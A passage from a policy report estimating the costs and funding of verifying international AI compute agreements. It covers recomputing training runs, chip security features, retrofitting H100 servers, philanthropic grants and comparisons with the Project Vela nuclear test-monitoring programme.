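| 1 minute | 0.3% | 16 | $4.8 million | 480,000 terabytes |
| 10 minutes | 3.1% | 64 | $19 million | 48,000 terabytes |
| 1 hour | 19% | 383 | $115 million | 8,000 terabytes |

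The original run would need 2,048 servers, worth about $614 million at the same price. Recomputation could therefore add from under 1% to 19% to the server cost, depending on how often the developer saves the model. Saving more often makes the trusted cluster cheaper but requires far more storage and may slow training. An interval of about ten minutes looks like a reasonable compromise.

The cost also depends heavily on how much cheating inspectors are willing to miss. If 10% of a run's segments are false, inspectors need only 29 checks to detect the cheating with the same 95% confidence. With hourly copies, they would repeat 1.8% of the run instead of 19%. A trusted cluster can also serve several data centres in turn, which would spread the cost of the building and guards.

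Even the most expensive case is far cheaper than a zero-knowledge proof of the full run, which would cost hundreds of times as much as the training. But the calculation leaves out any extra tests for forgeries, whose cost nobody can estimate yet.

#### New chip designs

Security features built into the chip itself give inspectors the clearest view of what the chip is doing, but owners cannot add new ones to old chips. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s early, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. They chose 4 million because one study estimated that Nvidia shipped nearly that many data-centre chips in 2023. Most of those were cheaper than an H100, so the $120 billion figure illustrates the scale of the cost and is not a forecast.

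Waiting for owners to upgrade as usual would cost far less, because they would pay only for the added security. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would take one to four years to add the features to all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop being useful for frontier AI, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

The added cost per chip is still a guess. Aarne and Petrie consider a design in which two rival blocs each supply their own security components, so that neither has to trust the other's. As an example, they suppose this would raise the overhead from 5% to 10% of the cost of the chip. For 4 million chips at $30,000 each, the overhead would rise from $6 billion to $12 billion, which is a tenth of the cost of replacing the chips immediately.

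### A calculation for a whole fleet

Combining the published percentages with chip shipments gives a rough cost for retrofitting a large number of servers. Baker and colleagues cite estimates that Nvidia shipped 500,000 H100s in 2023 and would ship 1.5 million to 2 million in 2024. At eight chips per server, the two years' shipments would fill 250,000 to 312,500 servers.

The assumed price of $300,000 per server is the middle of Kroll's range for that generation. The low case sets the cost of verification at 1% of the server's price, which is both the ideal target for network taps and the upper limit for the parts in MIRI's enclosure. The high case uses 10%, the most Cankaya would accept for a complete retrofit.

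| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 250,000 | 312,500 |
| Verification cost as a share of the server price | 1% | 10% |
| Verification cost per server | $3,000 | $30,000 |
| **Total** | **$750 million** | **$9.4 billion** |

This is a calculation, not a published estimate. Almost all of the difference between the two totals comes from the assumed cost per server, since the server counts differ by only a quarter. A pilot that measured the cost of equipping a few racks would therefore improve the estimate much more than a better chip count would.

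The totals cover equipment for one type of chip over two years, and Nvidia has sold many more chips since. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that the computing power of installed Nvidia chips was growing 2.3-fold a year. Equipping the chips installed today would probably cost several times as much. Installation, lost working time, inspectors and trusted clusters would add to the cost.

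A real agreement might also cover fewer machines, since it could exempt small data centres and would not apply in countries that had not joined. States could reduce the number of buildings to guard by moving their AI chips into a few large sites. However, if too many small sites were exempt, they could be used together to train a large model.

### Who would pay at this stage

Philanthropies and governments would have to pay for most of the prototype work. Ammann and Dalrymple think none of the usual companies has the skills, resources and incentives to develop the technology, at least not in time for the data centres now being built. They would accept public money, private money or a mixture.

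However, companies have reasons to fund some of the parts. Petrie and Aarne expect tamper-resistant hardware to be developed commercially because AI companies want to protect their model weights from theft. They therefore give it lower priority than enclosures that only reveal tampering. This is sensible for a funder with a limited budget, although a company protecting its own secrets may not build something that a foreign inspector would trust.

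Donated test hardware would help too, since a single current rack is worth more than any flexHEG grant made in 2024. IFP suggests the US government's Small Business Innovation Research grants for start-ups whose products have commercial potential.

Chipmakers and data-centre owners would probably pay for the equipment after that, and pass some of the cost on to customers. They have little published evidence to plan with. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would require an official analysis of the cost of implementing chip security mechanisms. The amendment is aimed mainly at smuggling, so even if Congress adopted it, the analysis would be more likely to estimate the cost of location checks than of network taps or recomputation.

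## Money received compared with money needed

Philanthropies have publicly earmarked between $6.9 million and $15.0 million for AI verification since 2023. The range is wide because Longview Philanthropy has announced $2 million to $10 million but has not published its awards. Almost all of the money is for chip-based mechanisms. The total is roughly a quarter to a half of the $30 million that Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple estimated for a prototype. No funder is known to have earmarked anything for equipping working data centres, which would probably cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars.

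### Funding and costs by approach

In the table, "research" includes everything up to a prototype, a "pilot" is a test on real racks of AI hardware, and "deployment" means equipping working data centres. The rows should not be added together, because a prototype and a pilot may use the same test hardware and the deployment figures cover different numbers of chips.

| Approach | Stage | Earmarked money | Status of the money | Cost, low to high | Basis of the cost |
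|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-based mechanisms | Research | $6.9 million to $15.0 million | $4.9 million to $5.0 million committed, the rest announced | $10 million to $100 million | Published estimate; a separate one is $30 million |
| Chip-based mechanisms | Pilot | None identified | None | $3 million to tens of millions, for test hardware only | Published prices |
| Chip-based mechanisms | Deployment | None identified | None | $6 billion to $12 billion | Calculation: 5% to 10% of the price of 4 million chips |
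| Cryptographic proofs | Research | None identified | None | No estimate found | None |
| Cryptographic proofs | Pilot | None identified | None | No estimate found | None |
| Cryptographic proofs | Deployment | None identified | None | $2 million to $10 million per $100 million training run | Published estimate, for proofs of random samples |
| Data-centre monitoring and recomputation | Research | Unknown share of Longview's call | Announced | About $0.3 million for one network device; no high figure found | Calculation |
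| Data-centre monitoring and recomputation | Pilot | Unknown amount for one red team | Committed | $3 million to tens of millions, for test hardware only | Published prices |
| Data-centre monitoring and recomputation | Deployment | None identified | None | $750 million to $9.4 billion | Calculation for two years of H100 shipments |

The total also leaves out what ARIA paid for its flexHEG reports and what the 2026 verification workshop cost, since neither amount is public.

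No earmarked money has been identified for cryptographic proofs at any stage, but defence agencies and blockchain companies pay for much of the same mathematics, so the gap matters less than the shortage of money for data-centre monitoring. Monitoring is the approach best suited to chips that companies have already installed, and some of the next experiments are cheap. The gateway device that Cankaya and colleagues proposed in June 2026 was still a "schematic design". Building a demonstration might cost about $330,000 in salaries, which is less than the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave TamperSec.

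### How far the money would go towards a prototype

The two philanthropic calls for chip-based work can be compared directly with the $30 million estimate:

- Low: $4.1 million + $2 million = $6.1 million, or 20% of $30 million.
- High: $4.1 million + $10 million = $14.1 million, or 47% of $30 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's separate flexHEG grants in 2024 raise the range to 23–50% of the money needed. Committed money alone covers about a sixth.

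Even these percentages overstate progress towards the coordinated programme that Ammann and Dalrymple wanted. In their IFP essay, they warned against "a disconnected collection of academic grants", which they expected to produce slow, scattered work with too little relevance to the latest hardware. The 2024 round consisted of nine separate grants, although companies received three-quarters of the money. If two teams each spend $500,000 on enclosures for different secure processors, funders have spent $1 million, but an integrated prototype may be able to use only one of the enclosures.

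Some of Longview Philanthropy's money may also go to conferences, licensing systems and other work that would not necessarily help produce a working flexHEG.

Ammann and Dalrymple published their estimate in 2025, after the 2024 flexHEG grants. If they meant $30 million of new money, those grants should not count towards it. Only Longview's call would count, and it would cover 7% to 33% of the $30 million.

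Later awards could help considerably. If Longview gave $10 million to a single focused research organisation, it would have a third of the estimated budget and one team responsible for the whole design. The same $10 million spread over 20 projects would probably achieve much less of the programme. Longview's awards are not public, so the range cannot yet be narrowed.

The choice of cost estimate affects this comparison even more than the uncertainty about awards. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million, so the money from the two calls could be anywhere from 6% to 141% of what a team needs. A detailed quote from a chip manufacturer would therefore be more useful to a funder than a more exact count of past grants.

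### Whether coding agents have lowered the cost

The cost estimates date from 2025, and AI agents have become much better programmers since then. In August 2026, IFP reported that the length of software tasks AI models can complete was doubling roughly every seven months. No published revision of the estimates accounts for this progress.

Petrie and Aarne's breakdown of the labour allows a rough estimate of how much coding agents could save. Two of their four projects, the record of the chip's work and the automatic rule checks, are mostly software. Together they need 28 to 38 person-years, or $7 million to $9.5 million at $250,000 per person-year. If coding agents halved that labour, the saving would be $3.5 million to $4.8 million, and a $30 million programme would cost about $25 million to $27 million. If the labour on these two projects cost nothing, the programme would still cost more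 than $20 million.

The saving could be somewhat larger, because designing a secure processor also involves a lot of code. But coding agents can do little to speed up the physical work of manufacturing the processor, building the enclosure and testing whether someone with a drill can get inside without setting off the sensors.

Coding agents also help attackers. IFP reports that AI hacking capabilities are doubling roughly every five months, so software that would have been secure enough in 2025 may not be by the time a treaty depends on it. Developers can use the same agents to find flaws before an attacker does, which should make some red-teaming cheaper. Agents have probably lowered the cost of building a first version, but it is less clear that they have made it cheaper to build one that a rival state cannot break.

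Cryptographic proofs may benefit more than chip-based mechanisms because most of the parts they still need are software. But there is no 2025 cost estimate for these proofs that could be revised.

### Checking the total against the number of researchers

The funding total can also be checked against the number of people in the field. IFP's optimistic estimate is that barely 50 people work on AI verification worldwide. No published figure was found for the yearly cost of a verification researcher, so the table uses an assumed range. The low figure would suit a junior academic and the high figure an experienced security engineer, both including overheads.

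| Assumed yearly cost per person | 50 people working half-time | 50 people working full-time |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $3.8 million | $7.5 million |
| $250,000 | $6.3 million | $12.5 million |
| $400,000 | $10 million | $20 million |

The earmarked money averages $2.3 million to $5.0 million a year over 2024 to 2026. Employing everyone in the field full-time at $250,000 per person would cost 2.5 to 5.4 times as much. Earmarked grants could pay for everyone only if most people worked part-time, salaries were low and Longview awarded close to its maximum.

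Most of the difference probably comes from general support for research institutes, university salaries and private investment. A tenth of the $45 million in broad support for RAND's centre, the Oxford initiative, IAPS and MIRI would be $4.5 million, enough to employ six people at $250,000 a year for three years. The check suggests that the documented total leaves out at least half of spending on the field, but it is crude because IFP's word "optimistic" implies that the true number may be below 50, and because the calculation covers salaries but not equipment.

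In 2025, Baker and colleagues counted $4.1 million granted for flexHEGs in 2024 and a further $2 million to $10 million expected from Longview, which they described as "including but not only for verification". The total matches the $6.1 million to $14.1 million calculated above. Both counts rely on the same two funders' announcements, so the match is not independent confirmation.

Baker and colleagues were not trying to count all funding. Their count omits the Survival and Flourishing Fund's smaller flexHEG grants, ARIA's commissioned reports and all general support, including the gifts that paid for their own paper. It also omits private investment and money for cryptographic research.

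### The precedent of Project Vela

IFP and Amodo both cite Project Vela, the American programme to detect foreign nuclear tests, as a precedent for AI verification. The Defense Department began it in September 1959 by funding the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, now DARPA), according to the National Research Council's *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997). Researchers wanted to detect smaller explosions, identify them reliably and locate them more accurately.

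In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. DARPA's *Vela* describes how the Vela programme's satellites watched for the light and electromagnetic signals of an explosion. ARPA also oversaw a worldwide network of seismographs to detect underground tests. The research had started about four years before the treaty, so the United States already had much of the technology when it needed to monitor compliance.

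#### What nuclear monitoring cost

Before 1970, the United States spent $202 million on the seismic work, excluding satellites. Consumer prices have risen about tenfold since the mid-1960s, so this is roughly $2 billion in today's money, or $200 million a year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's flexHEG grants in 2024 totaled about a fortieth of that yearly amount.

Seismic research remained comparatively well funded after the early expansion. ARPA's smallest yearly budget for it between 1970 and 1987 was $8 million, in 1979. That is about $35 million in today's dollars, or seven times the flexHEG grants of 2024.

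Better monitoring of other countries' tests was one of the "safeguards" that accompanied the 1963 treaty. The State Department's *Table Comparing FY 1964 Effort and Proposed Program for FY 1965* lists $101.1 million (about $1 billion today) for the Defense Department's share of this safeguard in fiscal 1964. ARPA's research, which probably included Vela, accounted for $51.0 million. The other half was for Air Force equipment, construction, operations and staff. Building and running the monitoring system therefore cost about as much as the research, even in the treaty's first year.

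In fiscal 1997, after the United States had signed a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, the Energy Department had $69.6 million for research on monitoring the ban, and the Defense Department had $29.1 million for research and systems development. The total was $98.7 million, or around $200 million today. Monitoring still needed substantial research money nearly four decades after Vela began, though these figures are too old to show what governments spend on nuclear verification now.

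#### Where the comparison fails

Much of the money for Vela paid for installing and operating equipment, so the cost of deploying AI verification is a fairer comparison than research grants. Vela's $2 billion for seismology falls within the $750 million to $9.4 billion estimated for retrofitting two years of H100 servers, although the similarity is partly coincidental.

Underground nuclear tests are also easier to detect than forbidden AI training. An explosion sends waves through the earth that seismographs in other countries can pick up without the testing state's permission. Satellites might detect the heat from a large data centre, but their images cannot show whether its chips are training a forbidden model. Inspectors would need equipment inside the building or help from people who work there.

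In its 1997 budget for nuclear monitoring, the energy department allocated $45.1 million to satellites and only $0.2 million to on-site inspection. AI verification would depend much more on equipment at the site, so the cost of nuclear monitoring is a poor guide to what AI verification would cost.

Vela's managers also did not have to redesign a commercial product. AI chips belong mostly to private companies, which replace them every few years and want to protect their models and customers' data. But those companies already pay for some of the security technology that verification needs, so AI verification could require more or less public money than Vela did. Vela is more useful as evidence that a government can fund this kind of research before a treaty and sustain it afterwards.

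### Whether more money would speed deployment

More money would probably speed up research. IFP says that most promising verification technologies are not yet working prototypes and are too far from commercial use for industry to develop alone. It also cites the industry-funded ZPrize competitions as an example of a fairly small amount of money producing rapid technical progress. The competitions awarded more than $4 million, about as much as the main flexHEG round, for faster zero-knowledge cryptography. Average speed-ups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, with a gain of up to 150 times in one category.

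Such gains would still not make complete proofs of frontier training affordable. On the more favourable estimate, proofs would need to be about 5,900 times faster. If each competition made them 11.3 times faster, four in a row would be enough, but at 2.3 times it would take eleven. Later competitions would probably achieve less, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first.

More money would not help immediately if there were nobody to hire. A $30 million programme could employ 40 engineers for three years, and 40 is four-fifths of IFP's estimate for the whole field. The programme would have to recruit from computer security and chip design, where people have other well-paid options.

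Steady funding would make recruitment easier. From 1991 to 1996, the US Air Force ran a university programme on detecting nuclear tests. The National Research Council reports that the programme's budget was unstable and that many leading seismologists chose not to take part. A security engineer may be similarly reluctant to leave a permanent job for a 12-month grant, so three years of guaranteed funding could attract better applicants than the same sum in a one-off round.

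#### Access to hardware

IFP calls access to advanced AI hardware "a major bottleneck" for prototyping. The bottleneck is partly financial, since a modern rack costs more than any flexHEG grant made in 2024.

The type of access matters as well as the amount. In October 2026, Nvidia committed $250 million of computing over five years to British AI safety research (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia commits $250M of compute to UK AI safety research*). Researchers would get access through Nvidia's cloud partners, but nothing had yet been agreed. The offer averages $50 million a year, ten times the flexHEG grants of 2024. The totals exclude it because it is private, in-kind support for adjacent research.

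Cloud access could be very useful to researchers who study proofs of training or whether two runs give the same result, but much less useful to a team that needs to splice a tap into a cable or cut open an enclosure. One donated rack might be worth more to that team than millions of dollars in cloud computing.

#### Chipmakers' cooperation

Outside researchers must rely on Nvidia to change its chips' design and may need its signature to install new firmware. A larger university grant would not remove these obstacles.

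*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers how the United States could run a national project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. It recommends a separate verification project and a defence contract with Nvidia to develop hardware-enabled mechanisms faster. The contract would pay for Nvidia's engineers' time and give the company a customer for the mechanisms. Philanthropists have less influence over a company of Nvidia's size, but funding a convincing prototype could help them persuade officials to offer a contract.

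#### Government demand

Developers also need to know what governments want to verify. Amodo asks companies and governments which claims are most important, because some tools can check only one kind of claim. For example, a power sensor might help show that a data centre is answering customers' questions and not training a model, but it could not show that the model had passed a safety test. Without guidance, funders could pay for a device that works well but that no agreement uses.

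This is a reason to favour tools that work for many rules, such as recomputation and secure enclosures, while governments are undecided, but not a good reason to wait. Scher and Thiergart note that some of the research needs "substantial serial time", meaning that one step has to finish before the next can start. A red team cannot attack an enclosure until engineers have built it, and if the attack succeeds, they have to design and manufacture another version. Even a much larger budget later could not make up for all of the time lost by waiting.

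Data-centre owners have little reason to deploy equipment for foreign inspectors unless a government requires it or a customer pays for it. Inspectors also need legal powers to enter buildings and examine records. Baker recommended in 2023 that states establish such powers and precedents early so that they could quickly close any gaps in verification once they had the political will.

Prototypes are therefore probably limited mainly by money and the supply of skilled people, and deployment mainly by government demand. Another $10 million could pay for several experiments that nobody has done yet, such as building the gateway device and having a red team attack it. But it would equip barely 1% of the H100 servers included in even the cheapest retrofit, and only if their owners agreed.
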